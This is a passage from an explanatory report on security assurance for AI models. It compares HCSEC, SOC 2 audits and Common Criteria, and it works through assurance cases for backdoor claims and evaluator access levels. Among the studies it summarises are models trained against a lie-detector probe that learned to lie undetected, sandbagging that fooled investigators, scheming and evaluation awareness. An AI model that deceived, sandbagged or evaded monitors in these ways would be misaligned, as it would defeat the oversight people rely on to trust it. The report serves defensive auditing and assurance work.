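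The expansion of Huawei's role ended because of US sanctions, not because of a discovery in the source code. The United States tightened the sanctions in May 2020, which forced Huawei to change the components in its products. The NCSC doubted that it and HCSEC could provide sufficient assurance for some of the redesigned equipment. In July the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. According to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, the government has not published the board's annual report since 2021.

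### SOC 2 reports

Many customers of online services ask for a SOC 2 report on how a company protects the systems and data it handles. For the report, an accounting firm examines the company's controls, meaning its routines and safeguards, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

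A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the company has described its controls fairly and designed them suitably as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

Suppose the operator of the fictional Assistant 4.2 has a control that keeps its attack monitor running at a fixed threshold. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor could read the procedure and check the setting that day. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor might also check the logs for 25 randomly chosen days. A clean sample would be useful evidence that the monitor was always on, but not proof. If the monitor had been off on 19 of the 181 days, a sample of 25 would miss all 19 about 5% of the time.

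SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers and others who need them, but similar audits of HCSEC's independence from Huawei are public. Ernst & Young carried them out under ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard. The firm concluded that the controls were suitable and operated effectively throughout 2019. It also listed exceptions, such as Huawei's late delivery on 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests.

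The audit excluded the quality of HCSEC's technical work and the competence of its staff. Similarly, a company can have a clean SOC 2 report even if its product has many vulnerabilities, because the auditor examines how the company runs its controls and doesn't search the product for flaws.

### What carries over to AI models

The claim about Assistant 4.2 already contains much of what a security target would, including the version, configuration, property and adversary. A shared protection profile would also require competing suppliers to support the same claim against the same attacker. Buyers would still need to read the profile's assumptions. If it assumed that nobody could tamper with the training data or weights, a supplier could meet it without looking for planted backdoors.

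Independent laboratories are also a sound model if someone protects their independence. The British arrangement relied on the annual audits, the NCSC's final say over which products HCSEC examined, and the release of findings to all parties at once. These protections did not always work. In 2019 Huawei received three reports on low-impact issues before the NCSC or the operators did, and the HCSEC Oversight Board complained that a contractual matter in 2020 had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar safeguards for AI, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

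Grading inspections by depth is harder to apply to AI models. Laboratories know roughly what it means to analyse a modular design and part of the source code, but they have no comparable procedure for model weights. A grade based only on access and effort could mislead buyers. The specialists who wrongly cleared Cedar in the sandbagging game had full access to its weights. Assurance levels for AI would therefore have to reflect how well the laboratory's methods detect known flaws, as well as how much access it had.

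HCSEC could read Huawei's source code but took years to connect it to the binaries in use. Linking an inspected AI model to the deployed one is easier in one respect, because inspectors examine the weights file itself. A matching hash and attestation from the servers can establish most of the link, but inspectors have difficulty interpreting the weights.

The closest AI equivalent of HCSEC's rebuild would be to repeat the training from the recorded data and code and check that the weights match. For a leading model, this could cost about as much as the original training run. The weights might also differ even if the records were accurate, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow over a long run.

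The distinction between the two types of SOC 2 report applies well to inspecting AI models. A backdoor scan examines one fixed file, so evidence from a single date can support a claim based on it. A claim about a run-time monitor needs evidence collected over a period, as in a Type 2 report.

### What does not carry over

At the higher levels of Common Criteria, evaluators start with a description of what the security functions should do, then examine how the design divides up the work, and then read the code that carries it out. They check that the design matches the description and that the code matches the design.

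AI models lack the middle part of this chain, the design. A developer may publish a document about how the model should behave, and the weights determine how it does behave, but nobody wrote a design that gives each layer a task. If an inspector finds a direction in layer 20 that suppresses warnings about insecure code, they have no design to check whether it belongs there. Researchers can try to reconstruct a design from the model's internals, but a reconstruction describes what the model does, including anything an attacker put there, so an inspector could find that the model matches it perfectly and still miss a backdoor.

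Testers of AI models also lack exact answers to check outputs against. A laboratory can recognise a faulty AES implementation from a single wrong byte, but a request for a computer program has many acceptable answers, and some bad ones look acceptable.

Conventional evaluators also know many of the flaws to look for. HCSEC's analysts could search for memory errors and default passwords because programmers have catalogued such flaws for decades and built tools to find them. There is no agreed list of flaws for AI models. Terms such as "backdoor" and "sandbagging" describe how a model behaves without specifying what an inspector should look for in its weights. A laboratory that reports finding no flaws in a model can therefore list the methods it used, but it can't claim to have checked for all the known types of flaw.

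Dykstra notes that traditional security analysis also assumes people are analysing an object that plays no part in the analysis. He argues that AI agents break this assumption because they write code, summarise evidence and explain their own actions. Inspectors of models face a similar problem with evaluation awareness, and with verbalizers built from earlier versions of the model under test.

The pace of change is another obstacle. The current Common Criteria, published in November 2022, was the first major revision since 2017. *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), from atsec, a company that evaluates products, gives a timetable that allows new evaluations to use profiles written for the previous version until the end of 2027. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) contains the same seven levels, and a standards catalogue already lists it as superseded, with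 the date 28 April 2026.

The transition from one edition to the next therefore takes about five years. The Jacobian lens, Microsoft's backdoor scanner and FlashProve all appeared in 2026. If a standard required laboratories to use a particular tool, the tool could be obsolete before many of them had learned to use it. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria partly solves this problem by adding a framework that lets specialists define evaluation methods for a particular technology. A standard for AI could similarly set the form of the claims and the rules for reporting error rates, and specify the tools in a separate document that experts update more often.

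Much of an AI service is also ordinary software, including the programs that load the weights, control access and store the signing keys, and evaluators can inspect these parts by established methods. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria allows different parts of one product to have different assurance requirements, and it has separate packages for products assembled from parts that laboratories have already evaluated. A laboratory could therefore award an EAL to the server software and report its findings on the weights separately. The certificate would have to make the division obvious, because a customer who saw only "EAL4" might assume that the laboratory had inspected the model just as thoroughly.

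## What argument and evidence would make a claim credible?

A supplier has no design to check a model's weights against, so it has only separate findings, such as a clean backdoor scan, a record of failed attacks and a matching hash. Someone has to explain why these findings support a security claim and what could make the reasoning fail. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power write such explanations as assurance cases, which are called safety cases when the claim is about safety.

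### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case arranges claims, arguments and evidence as a tree, with the main claim at the top, more specific subclaims supporting it, and the evidence at the bottom. Each join has an argument for why the lower items justify the one above. Engineers began to include explicit arguments in safety cases in the 1970s, and to organise those arguments around claims in the 1990s. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter version of the method, and several recent AI studies apply it.

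They want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim they support must be true. In their example, a test process is sound if the testers have a sound way to judge results, the procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software in use. This conclusion follows only if nothing else could go wrong, which is a side claim that needs its own evidence. If a step can't be made deductive, whoever writes the case has to acknowledge the gap. While a system is in development, the writer can mark the gap with a side claim that amounts to "something missing here".

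Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. If c is the claim and e the evidence, one measure of the evidence's weight is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that would be about as likely if the claim were false, and negative for evidence against the claim.

An undercutting defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim, such as the fact that a scanner has never been tried on the relevant kind of backdoor. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer's discovery of a working trigger. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible if its authors have searched thoroughly for defeaters and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Other doubts can remain if the authors know about them and have decided to accept them.

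AI models make the method harder to apply. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional cases rely on fixed specifications and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for AI cases, including mechanistic evidence, which would cover findings from a model's internals.

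### A case for one kind of backdoor

The supplier of a fictional model, Assistant 4.2, claims that it contains no planted backdoor of type T, meaning a fixed phrase of up to 20 words that makes the model insert faulty code. The supplier's scanner found nothing in the model, and in trials it caught 45 of 50 planted backdoors.

A clean scan does not prove that a model has no backdoor, because the scanner sometimes misses backdoors. The supplier can instead make a weaker claim, such as "The probability that Assistant 4.2 contains a backdoor of type T is below 0.25%." Its subclaims might be as follows.

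| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Before the scan, the probability was at most 1% | Records of who could change the data and weights; the origin of the training data |
| The scanner catches at least 80% of type T backdoors | Blind trials on copies of Assistant 4.2, some with planted backdoors |
| It wrongly flags at most 10% of clean models | The clean copies in the same trials |
| The scan used the same settings as the trials and found nothing | A signed log of every scan |
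| Customers use the weights that the supplier scanned | A matching hash and attestation from the servers |
| Side claim: a real backdoor would be no harder to detect than the planted ones | Attempts to evade the scanner by people who know how it works |

If all six are true, the main claim follows by arithmetic. Any remaining doubt is about a specific row, so a reader can locate it. A supplier with many models could write the argument once and fill in the details for each one. Assurance 2.0 calls reusable arguments of this kind "theories" (*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, 2024).

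### How much a clean scan is worth

Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, s the scanner's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. After a clean scan, the probability is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p = 1%, s = 90% and f = 5%, this is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.9405), or about 0.11%. The table shows how the result depends on sensitivity. The last column applies the measure of evidential weight to the clean scan.

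| True sensitivity | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan | Weight of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.21% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.53% | 0.31 |
| 5% | 1% | 0 |

In the last row, the scanner flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones, so its result carries no information. It would still report no backdoor 95% of the time, and a customer could not tell from the report that the scan was worthless.

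The false-alarm rate hardly affects a clean result. At a sensitivity of 80%, doubling it from 5% to 10% raises the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan from 0.21% to 0.22%. The rate matters much more when the scanner raises an alarm. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of a backdoor after an alarm is only 15%, so a supplier might reasonably suspect a false alarm, change the settings and scan again. If the supplier repeats this until a scan comes back clean and reports only that scan, the trial figures no longer apply, so the log has to include every scan.

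The claim uses a sensitivity of 80% because 50 trials are too few to establish 90%. A scanner that catches 80% of backdoors would catch 45 or more out of 50 about 5% of the time. Even a scanner that missed none of 60 backdoors could have a true miss rate close to 5% (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

The starting probability is a judgement, and it affects the result as much as the scan does. If an investigation had found that an insider altered the training data, a supplier might start from 20% instead of 1%. The same clean scan, at 90% sensitivity, would then lower the probability to about 2.6%. Access controls that cut the starting probability by a factor of ten reduce the final probability about as much as the scan does.

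A second scanner with the same error rates would reduce the probability from 0.11% to about 0.011%, but only if its misses are independent of the first scanner's. If it catches half of the backdoors that the first scanner missed, the probability falls to about 0.056%. If both scanners miss exactly the same backdoors, it stays at about 0.11%. Two scanners that both look for unusual attention scores are likely to miss some of the same backdoors.

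Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on evidence, because the inputs are subjective, but they find it useful to try a range of values. Doing so here shows that the result depends heavily on the scanner's sensitivity to a real attacker's backdoors, which is the hardest of these quantities to measure.

### What could defeat the case

Five defeaters apply to almost any claim that relies on a detector.

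| Defeater | Effect on the case | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has scored the detector on flaws of this type | Its sensitivity is unknown and could be no better than its false-alarm rate | Trials on type T backdoors in copies of the same model |
| The planted flaws are unlike real ones | The measured sensitivity applies to a different population | Several independent teams plant flaws by different methods |
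| The adversary knew how the detector works | The adversary could have built a backdoor that it misses | Trials in which the planting team has the detector |
| Training optimised against the detector | A clean result may mean that the model learned to evade it | Records showing that the detector played no part in training |
| The model has since changed | The finding is about a different model | A current hash and a new scan after each change |

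The published backdoor scanners and auditing games only partially answer the first two questions. Microsoft's scanner was tested on one trigger phrase per task, and the sandbagging game had only two sandbaggers.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that whoever planted a backdoor knew the scanner and reduced its sensitivity to 5%, and that the sensitivity is otherwise 90%. The overall miss rate is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.27, and the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is about 0.29%, which is too high for the supplier's claim. About 70% of the remaining risk comes from the informed adversary. A second scanner that the same adversary could evade equally well would reduce that probability only to 0.21%. The supplier would learn more by hiring people to try to evade the first scanner.

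*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to respond to a defeater: show that it is mistaken, change the system or the case so that it no longer applies, or record it as a residual doubt. The paper applies this to the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. If the doubt about timing remains, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is to set it aside and weigh the rest of the evidence, which concerns whether the monitoring detects attacks at all. They give no threshold for how much weight is enough, presumably because this depends on the system. In the backdoor case, setting aside the informed adversary would remove most of the remaining risk from the calculation, so the supplier should state that doubt next to the headline figure.

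*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests answering a rebutting defeater differently, by adding a subclaim that denies it. For Assistant 4.2, the subclaim could be "No tester or customer has found a phrase that makes the model insert faulty code", supported by records of how the supplier investigated each report.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of how a small change can make evidence worthless. A team has validated its way of judging test results on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed "a little". Unless the team knows more about how the old and new requirements relate, the validation has zero weight as evidence about the new ones. The same applies to using a backdoor scan of Assistant 4.1 as evidence about version 4.2 if the supplier trained 4.2 on new data.

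### Why the detector should stay out of training

Developers could use a lie detector during training to teach a model to be honest, but the model might instead learn to tell lies that the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI tested which of these happens.

Their dataset has about 65,000 simulated conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

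Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples. They then used it to help simulated human raters label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the probe missed scored 2, and a lie that it caught scored −1. This imitates raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood unless something alerts them to it. Finally, they trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights on these preferences. Three factors determined whether the models became honest:

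- The probe's sensitivity. A more sensitive probe made honesty more likely.
- The training method. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), it writes several answers of its own to each question, and training reinforces the ones that score best. This lets it explore.
- The penalty for changing. GRPO maximised R − βD, where R is the reward and D measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference model. A larger β made honesty more likely.

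In some settings, GRPO produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers and evaded the probe. GRPO produced honest models if either the probe's sensitivity or the penalty was high enough. DPO kept the deception rate below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

The scores help explain why exploration matters. Suppose the probe catches a share t of lies, and the model's choice of lies is unrelated to which ones the probe catches. The average score for lying is then 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is below the score for the truth whenever t is more than one third. Above that threshold, lying scores higher than the truth on average only if the model finds the kinds of lie that the probe misses, and GRPO gives it many attempts to find them.

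Developers have a commercial incentive to use a less sensitive probe, because each false alarm sends a truthful answer to a more expensive reviewer. In Cundy and Gleave's tests, the probe caught about 35% of lies under the strictest limit on false alarms, and 99.8% when it could flag 25% of truthful answers.

The study has limits as evidence about internal inspection. The models were small, and another language model was used to label their answers as deceptive or not; its labels matched people's 91% of the time. The probe also read the original model's activations, not the trained models', so the trained models evaded it through what they wrote. The study therefore does not show that they learned to hide deception in their own activations.

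The result is still a good reason not to train a model against a detector that will be used for assurance. After such training, an honest model and an evasive one will both pass the detector. A pass is then almost as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so it provides almost no evidence for the claim, even when the training did make the model honest.

Developers can still train with detectors. Cundy and Gleave think this approach can be a powerful tool in the right conditions. But the assurance case needs a separate detector, preferably built by different people using different data. Lies that evade the first detector may also evade the second, so the supplier should test for this.

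The separation also has to cover the choice between versions of a model. Suppose a supplier retrains a backdoored model up to 20 times and ships the first copy that passes a scanner with 90% sensitivity. If the scans are independent, the chance that at least one backdoored copy passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Repeated selection here has a similar effect to training the model against the scanner.

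### What reviewers found missing from a real case

Google DeepMind published one of the most detailed safety cases for an AI model in 2025. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). This conclusion follows if two premises are true. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running). The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, according to tests of its behaviour.

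Six reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to this case for about one day a week over three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they praise its explicit structure and DeepMind's decision to release the tests. They also found that it lacked much of what they needed to judge it:

- A definition of "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
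- A description of the system. They could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and monitors. The reviewers' own description had 11 components, and DeepMind had tested one of them.
- The setting. "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- An expiry rule. The case covered "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable sign that would end it sooner. Meanwhile, the company would be working to improve some of the abilities that the case said were absent.
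- Arguments linking tests to claims. DeepMind did not explain why its test tasks reflected the stealth that a model would need in real use.
- Evidence that the model had not been sandbagging on the tests.

The reviewers also disputed the first premise. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers gave two counterexamples that involved no stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 2024, and a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. These examples show that severe harm can happen by accident under ordinary oversight, but they are weaker evidence about scheming because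 the people involved were not trying to cause harm.

On the second premise, the reviewers found "moderate" confirmation that the model did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only "weak" confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in use, which is what the case needed to show. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern. Two reviewers also tried formal measures of evidential weight and found the exercise useful, but not the resulting numbers.

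The reviewers argue that behavioural tests alone cannot support such a high-stakes decision, partly because the claim is about abilities inside the model. Evidence from internals could help with the sandbagging gap, although Cedar's investigators had such evidence and still got the answer wrong at first. It would not help with most of the other gaps. Even a perfect reading of Gemini's activations would not define severe harm, show which employees can use the model, or set an expiry date.

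Some of the criticism depends on the purpose of the case. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision, while acknowledging that DeepMind may have meant it as research. They had little contact with the company and judged only what it had published, so DeepMind may have some of the missing material privately. DeepMind had also identified many of the defeaters itself, but the reviewers objected that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

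### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

A complete assurance case is of little use if the person who approves a release doesn't understand it. Approval without understanding is more likely now that language models can write convincing cases and companies are under pressure to release quickly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, proposes a way to check whether the approver understands the case.

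The decision-maker needs to understand the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the organisation framed the decision that way. A document called the Understanding Basis sets out why the available understanding of these is sufficient. It has to show that the argument is coherent, supported by facts and consistent with outside sources, and that its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. In the backdoor case, one simplification is to treat the planted backdoors as a random sample of real ones. That may be true enough for choosing between two scanners but not for approving a model that a hostile state might have targeted.

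The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. For each of the four subjects, they show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise their view. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. An assessor could ask the executive who approves Assistant 4.2 what a second clean scan would add if both scanners looked for the same signs. Someone who had only memorised the 0.11% figure would probably say the second scan makes the model ten times safer.

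Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Writing the documents led them to change the company's system and its safety argument, which suggests that the exercise helps the people who do it. They designed tests for all four subjects and all five abilities but have not given the tests to any decision-makers, so nobody yet knows whether they can distinguish people who understand a case from people who have only rehearsed it.

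### Keeping claims tied to their evidence

Even someone who understands a case today may be relying on outdated evidence next month. Dykstra proposes "accountable partial understanding" as a standard for systems that no single person can fully understand. It has six necessary conditions, which would apply to the backdoor case as follows:

- Bounded scope and explicit assumptions: the claim covers type T backdoors in version 4.2 and assumes an adversary who did not know the scanner.
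- Inspectable evidence: an auditor can examine the scan log and the trial results, not just a summary.
- Assigned responsibility: a named person accepts the remaining risk.
- Visible unknowns: a register lists the kinds of trigger that nobody tested.
- Actionability: the operator knows how to withdraw the model if someone finds a trigger.
- Maintenance: the supplier reviews the claim whenever the model or the known attacks change.

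Dykstra also wants evidence to be independent of whoever benefits from it. A coding agent that writes a patch, writes the tests for it and then reports that they passed has provided no independent evidence that the patch works. A check by a second model isn't independent either if that model has the same prompts, tools, data and incentives as the first.

He suggests two ways to check whether an organisation meets these conditions. The first, evidence linkage, is the share of claims that someone can trace to inspectable evidence, stated assumptions and a responsible person. If Assistant 4.2's case had 12 subclaims and an auditor could trace 9 of them, its linkage would be 75%. The auditor has to read the records as well as count them. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) found that checking only whether an AI agent's activity logs existed overstated what they could prove in 75% of 64 synthetic cases.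 Even full linkage doesn't make the evidence strong, because an auditor can trace a claim to a scan that detects nothing.

An auditor can measure invalidation latency by making a harmless change without warning, such as replacing an adapter in a test copy of the service, and timing how long the supplier takes to recognise which claims no longer hold. If this took 54 hours, and the supplier were equally slow with a live service handling 10 million conversations a day, customers would hold 22.5 million conversations before anyone flagged the outdated claims.

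Dykstra describes the framework as unfinished and admits that measures such as evidence linkage are difficult to put into practice. He doesn't say what score would be good enough. Invalidation latency is also harder to measure when a newly published attack invalidates a claim, because no file change marks the starting time. The supplier has to make someone responsible for following the research and deciding which claims it affects.

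## Who may look inside a model, and what do laws and standards require?

Most of the evidence in an assurance case for an AI model comes from the company that built it. Outsiders usually need that company's permission to repeat a backdoor scan or check a probe, because only the company holds the weights of a closed model. Customers therefore need to know who has looked inside a model, on what terms, and whether any law requires the company to allow outside inspection.

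### The possible inspectors

| Inspector | Access to internals | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's research staff | Full, at any time | Usually the highest, since they build many of the tools | None |
| The developer's internal auditors | Whatever management grants | Strong on records and controls, seldom on activations | Partial: they work outside the product team, for the same employer |
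| Contracted evaluators | Mostly queries, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Strong on testing; some specialise in deception | Partial: they rely on developers for access and may rely on them for fees |
| Government institutes | Set by voluntary agreement, sometimes with details of safeguards | Strong where they can hire specialists | No commercial tie, but governments have interests of their own |

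Government institutes already do a good deal of this work. The UK's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Since 2025, its mandate has also included looking for backdoors in rival countries' AI systems.

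Governments' ability to hire skilled staff depends heavily on pay. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI companies, say AISI recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering far more than normal government salaries. They urged the Commission to change its own hiring rules and expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

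RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that some outside evaluators now develop their methods with governments' national institutes. This may improve the methods, but a customer in another country might not see such an evaluator as neutral.

No single inspector combines full access, skill and independence, but several can divide the work. For the backdoor scan of the fictional Assistant 4.2, the developer's researchers could run the scanner. Internal auditors could confirm that the log includes every scan without needing to understand activations. An outside team could plant the backdoors for the blind trials.

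### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice tells developers to give evaluators appropriate access but doesn't define "appropriate" in detail. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access. They matched each level to one of the standards the code uses to explain "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

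| | AL1: black-box, minimal information | AL2 adds: grey-box, substantial information | AL3 adds: white-box, comprehensive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; written reasoning; a version without safety training; filters on or off | Retraining on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; filter scores | All activations, gradients and logits; retraining towards any objective; the filters themselves |
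| Information | System prompt; outline of the training data; list of safeguards | Tool settings; how the developer ran its own tests | Detailed make-up of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |
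| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Logits are the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Gradients measure how much a result would change if one of the model's numbers changed slightly.

For evidence from internals, the important step is from AL2 to AL3. Charnock and colleagues count activations as grey-box access in their general description but omit them from their list for AL2. An evaluator with only the access on that list could not train a probe. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but include selected activations in AL2. A contract for "AL2 access" should therefore specify what that includes.

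AL2 allows the retraining that exposed Cedar in the sandbagging game, and that retraining requires no activations. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may gain more from AL2 than from the extra access in AL3.

In practice, outsiders have often had less access than AL1. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and AISI each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR later had ten business days with Opus 5.5, half the 20 listed in the table. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum.

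Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information, so evaluators could have done this under private arrangements. They also accept that others may interpret the code differently.

### What Apollo Research and AVERI want

In May 2026, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on outside audits, argued that white-box access should already count as the state of the art for some tests. They were concerned with loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Models that recognise tests could pass such evaluations without being safe. The two organisations made three demands:

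1. Evaluators should receive, as a minimum, the model's raw written reasoning, the ability to retrain it, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and intermediate activations.
2. If a developer uses steering to make its model less aware of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
3. Outside evaluators should have access equivalent to the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

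The third demand puts the burden of proof on the developer. It would have mattered for Mythos Preview, where Anthropic's staff read the model's activations and steered the model, while outsiders had to rely on the published account.

Equal access alone might lead some companies to inspect their models less. A developer that never examines its model's activations would not have to share them with outsiders, while a developer that does examine them would have to share each new tool. The fixed minimum in the first demand reduces this problem because it applies whatever the developer does internally.

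Steering access would also need to let evaluators run the usual comparison with random directions and, preferably, supply their own. If they can only switch on the developer's direction, they can repeat the developer's result but not check it.

Apollo Research and AVERI claim that training suppresses signals in a model's activations less easily than signals in its output. That is plausible, but earlier research has trained models to evade internal detectors, and the probes in the sandbagging game misled investigators about models that weren't sandbagging. Both organisations also evaluate or audit AI companies, so they have a professional interest in wider access. The experiments on evaluation awareness still support their narrower point that outsiders who can't edit a model's reasoning or change its activations can't repeat the tests that measure how this awareness affects behaviour.

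### What deeper access could expose

Developers worry that an evaluator, or someone who steals an evaluator's password, could take the model. Even fairly limited access can reveal its design. A model computes its logits by multiplying its final activations h by a matrix W:

logits = W · h

Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and h has 4,096 numbers. Each list of logits has 128,000 entries, but every list is a mix of the same 4,096 columns of W. If an outsider collects 5,000 lists and stacks them, the matrix will have rank at most 4,096, which reveals the width of the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered details of this kind from token probabilities.

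Activations can reveal the weights themselves. The toy layer from the beginning had four weights, and its outputs before the negative number became zero were (−1, 3) for the input (2, 1) and (2, 1) for the input (2, 0). Someone who knows only these numbers can find the first output's weights, a and b, from two equations:

- 2a + b = −1
- 2a = 2

So a = 1 and b = −3, and the same method gives 0.5 and 2 for the other output. Recovering a real model would take far more data and work, because it has many layers of several kinds and an evaluator may see only some of the numbers. But unlimited access to activations still leaks information about the weights.

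Someone allowed to change a model during an inspection could also plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. Carelessness is another risk. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

### RUSI's access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to make the general worry about access more specific by rating how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. They held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity and policy. The table shows part of the resulting matrix, in which "High" means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it.

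| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

The researchers found some risk in every kind of access, including queries, which a rival could use to train an imitation of the model. They considered the ability to change the model's internals the most dangerous kind. Stolen credentials, and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends, made all the other risks worse.

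The matrix is seriously limited as a guide to decisions about probes because it puts reading activations and reading weights in one row. Copying the weights file gives a thief the whole model, which helps explain the "high" rating for theft. An evaluator who receives activations for 1,000 chosen prompts gets much less, but the matrix doesn't rate that access separately. A developer could cite the row to refuse access to either, even though only sharing the weights involves handing over the model.

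Steering changes a model's internals by altering its activations as it runs, and the effect ends when the alteration stops. But a poisoned weights file affects everyone who uses it later. Developers can largely keep both kinds of change from reaching customers by giving evaluators a separate copy of the model, deleting that copy afterwards and checking that the hash of the deployed weights hasn't changed.

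Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative because some of the attacks are hypothetical and developers publish little about incidents. Their matrix covers only closed models and excludes access by government regulators. Google supported the project. They aimed to match protections to the risks of each evaluation, and they list technical, procedural and contractual measures for doing so. They did not conclude that developers should keep evaluators out.

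### Inspecting a model without taking it away

Developers can offer three kinds of arrangement that keep the weights under their control.

In an **isolated environment**, the evaluator's software runs on a locked-down system that holds the model, and only approved results leave it. The attested environments described earlier can also hide the evaluator's tests from the developer.

In on-site work, evaluators use the developer's machines in a controlled room. Charnock and colleagues point to practices from other industries, such as background checks, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks.

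With a restricted interface, the evaluator sends a request over a network, and the developer's system runs it on the model and returns the result. For example, an evaluator could submit a probe that gives one score per token. For a document of 1,000 tokens, the evaluator would receive 1,000 scores instead of many millions of activations.

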